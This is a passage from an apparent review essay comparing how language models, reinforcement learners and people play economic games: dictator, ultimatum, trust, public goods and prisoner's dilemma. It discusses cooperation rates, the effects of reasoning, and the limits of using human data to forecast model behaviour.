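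However, Aher and colleagues asked the model to predict what somebody else did. A language agent with a budget has to make the decision itself, and later models that played for themselves behaved quite differently. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models play with a hypothetical $100 and collected 100 valid answers per decision. As a responder, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted $1 in all 100 runs. Two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also accepted less than people do, while DeepSeek-V3 was the only model that did not. As a dictator, GPT-4o gave away $50 every time, and DeepSeek and Qwen also gave more than people do.

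No player in Fehr and Schmidt's theory would make both of GPT-4o's choices. Giving away half requires a guilt weight of at least 0.5. Accepting $1 when the other player gets $99 leaves a gap of $98, so the envy weight can be at most about 0.01. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and GPT-4o's choices imply the reverse. Those choices might suit a helpful assistant that is generous and never retaliates. But accepting $1 is also the textbook answer, and the two explanations would predict different behaviour in other games.

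Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, found much the same among responders. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the instructions from an earlier human experiment. All three models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins out of 100, whereas people's acceptance rises gradually with the offer. The models' offers looked more human. GPT-4o's centred on 40 coins and Claude's peaked at 50, while Gemini offered 40 almost every time. Kitadai and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero so that each model always gave its most likely answer, which itself removes much of the variety.

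They then gave each simulated player the profile of a real person from an American survey, including 21 measures of traits such as altruism and willingness to punish. With these profiles, responders refused more of the unfair offers, and for GPT-4o the distance between simulated and human responses fell by about two thirds. The models can therefore come close to the human pattern, but not by default, and their default behavior matters more for forecasting.

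### Trust that hardly depends on being repaid

In the trust game, a player may send money in the hope of repayment or simply as a gift. Economists separate the two motives with a dictator game in which the experimenter still triples the money but the recipient cannot return any. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran both games on GPT-4 and other models of that generation, which played 53 invented characters with names, jobs and backgrounds.

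| Average sent, out of $10 | Recipient can repay | Recipient cannot repay |
|---|---|---|
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates repayment as people do, because it sent more when repayment was possible. But the effect was much smaller for GPT-4 than for people. When repayment was impossible, people sent $2.40 less and GPT-4 sent 60 cents less. GPT-4 still sent more than 90 percent of what it sent when repayment was possible, compared with 60 percent for people. The difference for GPT-4 was only marginally significant, and Llama2-13b showed no such tendency.

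GPT-4 came close to the human level in the trust game, but apparently for a different reason. Someone predicting from human data would have expected a large drop when repayment became impossible. The models also trusted humans somewhat more than they trusted other language agents. Human data cannot directly predict that difference, which matters for any market where agents deal mainly with each other.

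Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, found a bigger failure when they tested whether GPT-4 repays kindness. They used games by the economists Charness and Rabin, in which a player chooses between two fixed divisions of points. In one game, GPT-4 received 400 points either way and decided whether the other player got 400 or 750. It chose 750 in 87 percent of trials. In a second version, the other player could have taken a guaranteed 750 points and left GPT-4 with nothing, but let GPT-4 decide instead. In the same position, 94 percent of people choose the generous option. GPT-4 did so less than half the time, so a kind act made it less generous, although it did punish unkind acts.

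Another of these games offered a choice between keeping 800 points and splitting them evenly. When the other player had no prior move, GPT-4 kept everything in 13 percent of trials, whereas 78 percent of Charness and Rabin's participants did. GPT-4 kept everything far more often after the other player had acted kindly.

Leng and Yuan also estimated the weight GPT-4 gives to the payoff of a partner who has less, on a scale equivalent to Fehr and Schmidt's β. They obtained 0.370, close to the 0.423 that Charness and Rabin had estimated for people. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 behaves as people do, because a model that gives too much at first and too little after a kindness can still have an average close to the human one.

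### One model is one subject

In 2024 Mei and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a large international sample of people in what they called a behavioural Turing test. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 passed in most games but was detectably more trusting and generous than people in the trust game. It also avoided purely selfish choices, such as giving $0, which people often make. Later summaries sometimes omit these exceptions. For example, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) includes the trust game among the games where GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from random people in over 50 countries.

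The test is easier to pass than its name suggests. The researcher draws one choice at random from the model and one from a person, then checks which is more common among people. The model passes if its choice is at least as common as the person's in more than half of such comparisons. Suppose 40 percent of people give half, 35 percent give nothing, and the rest give other amounts. A program that always gives half would win or tie every comparison, since no choice is more common among people. It would pass even though it never keeps everything, as 35 percent of people do.

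Wang and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They measured how much people's and each model's answers varied across five decisions, including two from other games, as a share of the possible range. People scored 0.231, Llama-3.1-8B 0.218, GPT-4o 0.054 and DeepSeek 0.030. Yet GPT-4o passed the Turing test in every game, while Llama, whose variation was closest to people's, failed in two.

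The lack of variety in a model's answers is less strange if the model counts as one participant, because asking GPT-4o the same question 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people. The narrow range of answers therefore matters mainly for predicting how groups of copies will behave, since these groups lack the human mixture of selfish and generous players.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, tried to restore the mixture. In a 2026 revision, they gave six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek, 100 times each. Without further instructions, the models differed from people and from each other, even though the original experiment is almost certainly in their training text. Llama tended to choose selfishly, while the others tended to choose the largest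 total payoff.

Horton and colleagues then created three types of player by telling a model to care only about its own payoff, only about the total, or only about fairness. For each model, they calculated the mixture of types that best matched people's choices. Selfish players made up 51 to 56 percent of the best mixtures, and most of the rest were players told to care about the total. Fairness players made up 10 percent of the mixture for GPT-4o and were absent from the mixtures for the other models. According to Cera Palatsi and colleagues, the best mixture in the first version of the study, which used GPT-3, a model several years older, had 52 percent selfish players.

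This stable figure mainly describes people. The models followed their instructions almost perfectly, so a selfish player built on GPT-3 chooses much like one built on GPT-4o, and the calculation fits the same three types to the same human choices each time. The finding about models is that, by default, most were less selfish than the mixture of types needed to match people.

Horton and colleagues tested the mixtures on new two-stage games. The mean squared error between simulated and human choice rates was 0.182 for the uninstructed models and 0.094 for the mixtures. This error is the same in either direction, so using human choice rates to predict the uninstructed models would also have given an error of 0.182. Guessing that a model picks each option half the time gives an error of at most 0.25. If perfect prediction were possible, human choice rates would therefore have removed at most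 27 percent of that guess's error, and possibly none of it.

### Where each forecast comes closest

The table below compares the games. The third column gives the predicted behavior of a reward learner that ignores future rewards, the relevant kind of learner when strangers play a single round.

| Decision | People | Short-sighted reward learner | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | 28% on average, often nothing | Nothing | GPT-4o: 50% every time |
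| Ultimatum offer | 40% on average | Lowest available | Mostly 40% or 50% |
| Response to a very low offer | Often refuse | Accept | GPT-4o: accept 1% |
| Amount sent in the trust game | 50% on average | Nothing | GPT-4: 69% |

The human record is closer to the language models' average behavior in three of the four decisions. The exception is the response to low offers, where the models behave like the short-sighted learner or game theory's rational player. The human record's advantage is also partly luck. An uninformed guess of "half" would have predicted GPT-4o's gift in the dictator game exactly, while the human average misses it by 22 percentage points. A far-sighted Q-learner predicts fair offers and high trust about as well as the human record does, but, like the human record, it wrongly predicts that responders will refuse low offers.

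Human experiments are a worse guide to whether a change in the game will raise or lower what a model gives. GPT-4 sent less when the trustee could not repay, as people do, but the drop was only a quarter as large. Kindness made GPT-4 less generous, whereas it makes people more generous. People also give less in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the split, than in the ultimatum game. GPT-4o gave more, 50 percent as a dictator against about 40 percent in the ultimatum game, although these figures come from two studies with different instructions.

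There is much less evidence on how play changes over repeated rounds, because most of these tests lasted one round. If a language agent learned from payoffs as the Q-learners do, its trust should fall during the early rounds with a new partner, before any recovery. A ten-round game would be long enough to look for this fall.

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and Affonso found that cooperation changes sharply between generations, so newer models may not play the same way. If they do accept very low offers, human experience could mislead anyone designing a market for them. Human proposers offer around 40 percent partly because responders may reject low offers. A proposer who deals with thousands of copies of a model that accepts $1 out of $100 faces no such risk, and a self-interested person or trained network would soon learn to offer $1.

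## Contributing to a common fund: public goods games

Dictator, ultimatum and trust experiments usually involve two players and a single round, so they reveal little about how cooperation develops in a group. Economists study this with the public goods game. In the standard version, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including anyone who contributed nothing. If player i contributes c_i, that player's payoff for the round is

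20 − c_i + 0.4(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)

Each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but leaves the giver 0.6 tokens worse off. If all four players contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

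The loss of 0.6 is the same whatever the others do, so a self-interested player contributes nothing. As in the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, repeating the game ten times doesn't change this if all the players are rational and expect each other to be.

### Why people's contributions fall

People start by contributing about half their tokens, and contributions then fall from round to round without quite reaching zero. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports a fall of 0.91 tokens a round in data that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter collected from 96 people in St. Gallen.

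In 2001, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr found evidence that contributions fall because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, rather than because people slowly learn the selfish equilibrium. They asked people how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. According to Teo, a typical conditional cooperator adds 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token the others give.

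Contributions in such a group can fall even if nobody becomes more selfish. Suppose each player expects the others to repeat their last contribution and gives seven eighths of that amount. If everyone starts by giving 10 tokens, each gives only about 3 by the tenth round. They give less because they expect less from each other. With partners who kept giving 10 tokens, the same players would have kept giving 8.75.

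In 2000, Fehr and Gächter added a second stage in which players see each other's contributions and can pay to punish each other. In the usual version, each token spent removes three from the target. According to Teo, people contribute 3.0 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it. Theory predicts no difference, because a self-interested player would never pay to punish in the last round. Herrmann and colleagues later found that in some societies people also punish high contributors, which weakens the effect.

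### What reward learners do with the same payoffs

Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, simulated 1,000 naive learners in a simplified game where each chose whether to contribute, and contributing always earned 0.5 less than not contributing. Under all three learning rules they tried, the agents began by choosing more or less at random and drifted towards free-riding.

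The Q-learners settled into free-riding about 70 percent of the time. Their remaining contributions came from exploration, not generosity, because these agents choose partly at random. The odds of free-riding depend exponentially on the gap between the two actions' scores. With the settings that Hu and colleagues used, a gap of 0.5 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance of free-riding.

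Researchers in deep MARL use a video-game version called Cleanup, in which players contribute by cleaning a shared river. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) reports that plain reward learners maintained cooperation less well than agents with a dislike of being ahead, much like Fehr and Schmidt's guilt weight. The designer had to build in this dislike, but with it, groups of five found solutions in which two members did the cleaning.

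Ten rounds are far too few for most of this learning. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran Roth and Erev's learning rule in the standard four-player game, and contributions fell by only 3 percentage points over ten rounds, whereas those of simulated conditional cooperators fell from 48 percent of their tokens to 7 percent. So a reward learner new to the game will hardly change in ten rounds, while one that has finished training will contribute little from the start.

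### Contributions that stay flat or rise

Bin Tareaf also had small open-weight language models play the game in groups of four copies. The table shows some of the results.

| Share of tokens contributed | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Simulated conditional cooperators | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% |
| Gemma2-9B | 50% | 99% |
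| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |

In the first round, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed within 10 percentage points of the human level. By the last round, none did. Seven had increased their contributions, three had kept them the same, and only Qwen3-32B, which had started well below the human level, had reduced its contribution.

The first-round match is weak evidence that human experiments are a good guide, because an uninformed guess that the models would contribute half would have been just as accurate. For the three models that never changed their contributions, an inexperienced reward learner predicts the course of play better than human behavior does, but neither predicts the rise in contributions.

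Teo tested whether a better choice of settings would reproduce the decline in contributions seen in human groups. The study ran the Qwen 2.5 family of models in 360 combinations of size, sampling temperature, numerical precision, prompt wording, and base or post-trained version, with 24 groups of four for each combination. At every model size, contributions rose on average, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions never fell as fast as in the human groups, and the few combinations where they fell at all used one small model with competitive wording.

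The largest model nevertheless responded much as people do when Teo told it what the other three would contribute and asked for its own contribution, a test similar to one Fischbacher and colleagues ran with people. For each extra token from the others, the model added 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, depending on the temperature, which is close to the human range. Smaller models responded less. Teo concludes that the largest model can respond to others' contributions but doesn't revise its beliefs about them during the game.

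The slope alone doesn't establish that conclusion. If every player gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 of the others' average, contributions will settle at 10 tokens, because 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. They would stay there even if every player correctly predicted what the others would give. Flat contributions could therefore come from a generous amount that players give regardless of what others do, instead of a failure to update their beliefs.

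Teo's evidence about the end of the game is harder to explain in this way. When the prompt announced the final round, a rational player would have contributed nothing, and people typically cut their contributions somewhat. The largest model contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. It did contribute 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the type of game even though it usually didn't respond to the final round. This lack of response may be a limitation of small models, since Teo notes that the larger ones Affonso tested did defect in the last round.

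### How an average hides the process

A model that contributed 6 tokens in every round would almost exactly match the average for people whose contributions start at 10 and fall by 0.91 a round, which is 5.9 over the whole game. But it would contribute about 4 tokens too few in the first round and 4 too many in the last. If one player began to free-ride, conditional cooperators would contribute less once they noticed, while the model would still contribute 6.

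The same problem arises with punishment, which raises contributions in human experiments by changing what people do next. In Teo's study, the option to punish instead lowered final-round contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Bin Tareaf found a fall in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible, by as much as 53 percentage points, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment.

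Three of the six model sizes Teo tested also punished high contributors more than low contributors. People who punish high contributors may be retaliating for punishment they have received, but two of these three models did it in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The largest model did punish low contributors. Teo warns that the pattern may not be reliable, because it changed with the wording of the prompt.

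### Reasoning lowers giving, though not always by much

Most of the models in these two studies were not reasoning models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers. In its one-round public goods game, four players each have 100 points and contribute either all or none of them. The experimenter doubles the contributions and splits them equally among the players, so a player who contributes ends up with 50 fewer points than if they had kept their 100.

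| Contributions in 100 games | Ordinary model | Reasoning model or mode |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning also reduced giving in the dictator game and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for models from all four developers. Results were mixed in the three other games, which measured willingness to punish. When another player had harmed a third, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 paid to punish in 59 percent of trials and GPT-4o in 98 percent, but DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more than its ordinary one.

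Since the paired models may differ in other ways, Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 to 33 percent when it had to write out fifteen steps before choosing. Asking it to reflect on its first answer lowered cooperation by a similar amount.

Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more, although researchers still dispute whether deliberation makes people selfish. Human experiments may therefore predict that reasoning reduces cooperation, but they don't explain why extended thinking nearly eliminated Gemini's cooperation and barely reduced Claude's.

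Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four, without telling them how long the game would last. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20 percent of the time throughout. In mixed groups, GPT-4o cooperated less as the game went on and o1 cooperated more. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5 percent at the start to below 50 percent at the end. Both models responded to their partners here instead of contributing at a constant rate.

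*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach for language models. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that didn't, then contributed up to 20 tokens to their group's fund. People in the original experiment often started in the group without sanctions, but most eventually moved to the group with them.

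| | Tokens contributed | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama's contributions and choice of institution look like those of human players, but it almost never punished anyone. It reached the same result as humans by rewarding contributors, so human experiments would be a poor guide to what happens if the designer removes the option to reward.

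The reasoning models failed in several ways. Contributions by o1-mini fell to zero. At low and medium reasoning settings, o3-mini gave roughly half its tokens in every round, whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at the high setting switched back and forth between contributing and free-riding, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of each.

### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

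The collective-risk dilemma in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is a public goods game with a target. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining money with probability p. The fair share is 20 units, or 2 a round. If everyone contributes that much, each player keeps 20 for certain, and if no one contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. These amounts are equal at p = 0.5, so at lower risk the group earns more on average by contributing nothing.

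Human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1. Four of the five language models contributed close to the fair share at every positive level of risk. A strong dislike of risk could explain that, but not why four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect.

In separate calls, the experimenters asked whether paying the fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Three of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna, usually answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

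Average contributions can be a poor guide to whether a group succeeds. Qwen3-235B contributed about 18 units per game, close to the fair share of 20, but its groups reached the target in only 2 percent of games. It typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups of five copies of Gemini and one copy of Qwen reached the target in 11 of 30 games, whereas groups made up only of Gemini always reached it.

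### Two kinds of free rider

A reasoning model that free-rides might resemble either a naive learner or game theory's rational player. The results of the one-round games fit the rational player better. o1 kept its points in 80 of 100 games without ever having received a payoff, whereas a naive learner with no experience would have contributed about half the time. It seems unlikely that OpenAI rewarded o1 for playing such games in training. In its written reasons, o1-mini also argued from the rules, calling free-riding the "optimal strategy" where nobody can impose sanctions, though written reasons can be rationalizations.

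The prompt can have the same effect as reasoning. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports that, in a language-model version of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, telling agents to maximize their final earnings left contributions near zero. A rational player with this goal would do the same, and the agents did so without being trained on the game.

In longer games, the decline in o1-mini's contributions could be that of a naive learner or of a conditional cooperator whose partners are giving less. Scripted partners could separate these explanations. Suppose three partners contribute 10 tokens in every round of a long game with a known end, and the agent knows they will. A rational player would give nothing from the first round. A conditional cooperator would keep giving because its partners do. A naive learner would start by giving about half its tokens,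 then give less as it learns that keeping them earns more.

Changing the return on contributions would test the rational player more directly. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained deep reinforcement learners on games in which the multiplier varied, so that contributing was sometimes the best choice even for a selfish player. In the four-player game, contributing is the best choice for a selfish player once each token returns more than 1 token to its giver. If the experimenter announced a return of 1.2, a rational player would switch from contributing nothing to contributing everything in the next round. A naive learner trained only on a return of 0.4 would keep free-riding until a few chance contributions had paid off. A model that never switched would fit neither the rational player nor the naive learner, because it would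 be following a habit of selfishness.

The answer would affect how to get such agents to contribute to a shared fund. Keeping a token gains a player 0.6, so announcing a fine of 0.7 for each token withheld should make a rational player contribute at once. A naive learner would start contributing only after paying the fine repeatedly.

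## Cooperating with one partner or many: the prisoner's dilemma

A public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma when two players each contribute everything or nothing, and each contributed token returns more than half a token but less than a whole one to each player. Researchers have given this smaller game to people, reinforcement learners and language models, varying whether the players meet once or many times and whether they keep the same partner.

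### How often people cooperate

People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in a one-round game, according to a meta-analysis by Mengel that Affonso uses as a benchmark. In games with a known last round, cooperation declines and usually ends between 10 and 20 percent.

People cooperate more when they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports results from a 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing partners. In a large network experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, people played with several neighbours at once. They cooperated 37 to 41 percent of the time when their neighbours stayed the same, and 29 to 32 percent when the experimenters reshuffled them every round.

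Theory predicts no cooperation when players know which round is last. They gain nothing by cooperating in that round, so they gain nothing by cooperating in the round before, and so on back to round 1. This argument is called backward induction.

The argument holds only if each player is certain that the other will follow it. In 1982, Kreps and colleagues showed that a little doubt can make it rational to cooperate until near the end. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. The partner might be playing tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. If the partner turns out to always defect, a player who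 opened with cooperation can switch to defection in the second round and lose only 1 point. A selfish player choosing between these two plans should therefore open with cooperation if the chance of meeting tit-for-tat is greater than 1 in 19.

### Learners that defect and learners that don't

Naive learners usually cooperate less than people. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude from Sandholm and Crites (1996) and Foerster and colleagues (2018) that agents learning independently in one-round social dilemmas tend to converge to defection.

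Foerster and colleagues also designed a way out for repeated games, called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). A naive learner adjusts its own strategy, θ₁, to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats the partner's strategy θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next learning step will make. This change depends on θ₁, because the partner learns from how the agent treats it. A LOLA agent can therefore discover that punishing defection pays, since the partner learns to defect less. When two LOLA agents learned together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they arrived at tit-for-tat. LOLA is a designed remedy, however, so it doesn't show how naive learners behave.

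Ordinary reinforcement learners can be expected to defect in a single round, but they don't always defect in a repeated game if they can remember the previous round. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning can converge to the cooperative strategy Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), simulated learners settled on Grim, which cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects.

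A learner's results after a few rounds can mislead in the other direction. Bin Tareaf ran Roth and Erev's learning rule for ten rounds, and it cooperated 42 percent of the time. A learner that starts at random cooperates about half the time before it has learned anything, so this result may fall within the 20 to 50 percent range that Bin Tareaf takes from human studies because of where the learner started.

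### Twenty-five models, from 1.5 to 71.5 percent

Affonso's study, published in April 2026, is the widest survey of how language models play such games. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with 51,906 trials. The study labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, and randomized the letters and their order. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds and the full history of play.

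The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows five of the models.

| Cooperation (%) | Overall | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
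| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The human figure of 37 percent lies near the middle of the range, but the comparison is loose. Affonso's rates pool ten games, and only four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The others include three public goods games and the El Farol bar problem, in which players decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't crowded. Most of the trials also lasted ten rounds, while the human figure comes from single rounds.

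Affonso identifies three patterns in how the models ended their games. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games up to round 9 but never in round 10. The selfish player described by Kreps and colleagues would behave this way, which is also the best reply to tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10, when its partner could no longer punish defection.

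Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that the model doesn't apply backward induction. The table somewhat supports the second, simpler explanation. Opus 4.6 nearly always copied its partner's last move, and its cooperation barely changed between rounds 9 and 10. A tit-for-tat player that ignored the approaching end of the game would produce the same numbers.

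None of these patterns quite matches human play. People cooperate less as the end approaches, but some still cooperate in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer, with its cooperation rate falling from 61 percent in round 9 to 32 percent in round 10.

### Opposite trends, and what they rest on

The fall in cooperation among OpenAI's models and the rise among Google's come mainly from small, cheap models. OpenAI's decline runs from GPT-4o Mini, which cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, through GPT-4.1 Mini (38.5 percent) to GPT-5 Mini (6.3 percent) and GPT-5 Nano (1.5 percent). But the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, up from 23.0 percent for GPT-5.3. Google's rise ends with Gemini 3 Flash at 56.8 percent, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 percent of the time.

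Small and large models also faced different partners. Sixteen models, mostly small, played each other as well as scripted opponents. The nine large ones played only scripted opponents, such as tit-for-tat or "always cooperate", once each per game. This difference may partly explain why Anthropic's large models cooperated about 70 percent of the time and its small Haiku models about 40 percent. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72 percent of the previous rounds, and Haiku 4.5's in only 50 percent.

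If both models had kept their habits but met partners who cooperated half the time, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated in about 49 percent of rounds after the first, and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. The actual gap in those rounds was about 32 points, so the difference in partners could explain more than half of it. But some of Opus 4.6's partners probably cooperated because it did, which would make this estimate too high.

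Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer generations since, so none of the 25 is a current flagship. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (May 2026) tested several models of the same period, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. It simulated populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. The outcome again correlated most strongly with the model's developer. But GPT-5.4 Mini produced cooperative populations in 70 percent of runs with one style of prompt, so the decline among OpenAI's small models may not have continued.

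### A human pattern after four steps of filtering

Cera Palatsi and colleagues made a more detailed comparison with people. They recreated an experiment from a games festival in Barcelona, where more than 500 people played one-round games with random opponents. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points, and mutual defection 5. The payoff for cooperating with a defector ranged from 0 to 10, and the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 15, which gives 121 games. Only 25 are prisoner's dilemmas, and in some of the others cooperation is the selfish choice.

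The original experimenters sorted the human players into types. For example, "envious" players, 30 percent of the total, cooperated only if the other player couldn't come out ahead as a result. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rules for these types imply defection for everyone except the 17 percent who always cooperated and the 12 percent who followed no consistent strategy. If the inconsistent players cooperated half the time, the implied cooperation rate would be about 23 percent.

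Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested three small open models. The table shows how far each forecast typically was from a model's cooperation rate in a given game. The figures are square roots of the mean squared differences that Cera Palatsi and colleagues report.

| Typical error, in percentage points | Forecast from people | Forecast from Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 30 |
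| Mistral-7B | 30 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 19 |

Human play was therefore the better guide to Llama and Mistral, and equilibrium the better guide to Qwen. All three models are small, so neither size nor age explains the difference. Cera Palatsi and colleagues suggest that either Qwen's training included more game theory or Qwen reasons better about the payoffs.

Llama's resemblance to people depended heavily on how Cera Palatsi and colleagues obtained its answers. Its choices looked almost random when they asked for a single letter. When they let it write a long answer and had Qwen extract the choice, Llama cooperated more in the games where cooperating served the player's own interest. Its choices became more like people's when the prompt led it through the reasoning step by step. The close match appeared only after they also used Qwen to discard answers with errors in arithmetic or logic.

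They had also rewritten the instructions repeatedly, for example to tell the models that beating the other player brought no prize, because the models had been defecting to "win" even in games where this hurt both sides. These steps are reasonable in a study that uses models in place of human subjects. For forecasting, though, the 18-point error applies to Llama with its poor answers filtered out, and an agent at work has no such filter unless its designer adds one.

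Bin Tareaf found that unfiltered play can be fragile. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, ten of twelve open models cooperated at least 73 percent of the time and the other two at most 7 percent, all outside the human range. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99. Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned a player more than defecting, even in the last round. Three of ten models still defected in the last round, which suggests that they were following a remembered script.

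### The right curve with the wrong players

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the network experiment with language models in place of people. In one version, 625 players each had four neighbours on a grid. In the other, 604 players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Each round, every player chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and players earned nothing otherwise.

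Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models on the grid, which cooperated at very different rates. They chose a version of Llama 4 for the remaining tests because its average was closest to the human data. Its cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as people's had. It also cooperated at similar rates on both networks, as people had, contrary to theories that predict more cooperation where some players have many more neighbours than others. Because the model was selected for its fit on the grid, its results on the uneven network are better evidence than its results on the grid.

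| Average cooperation (spread between players) | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, reshuffled neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, reshuffled neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

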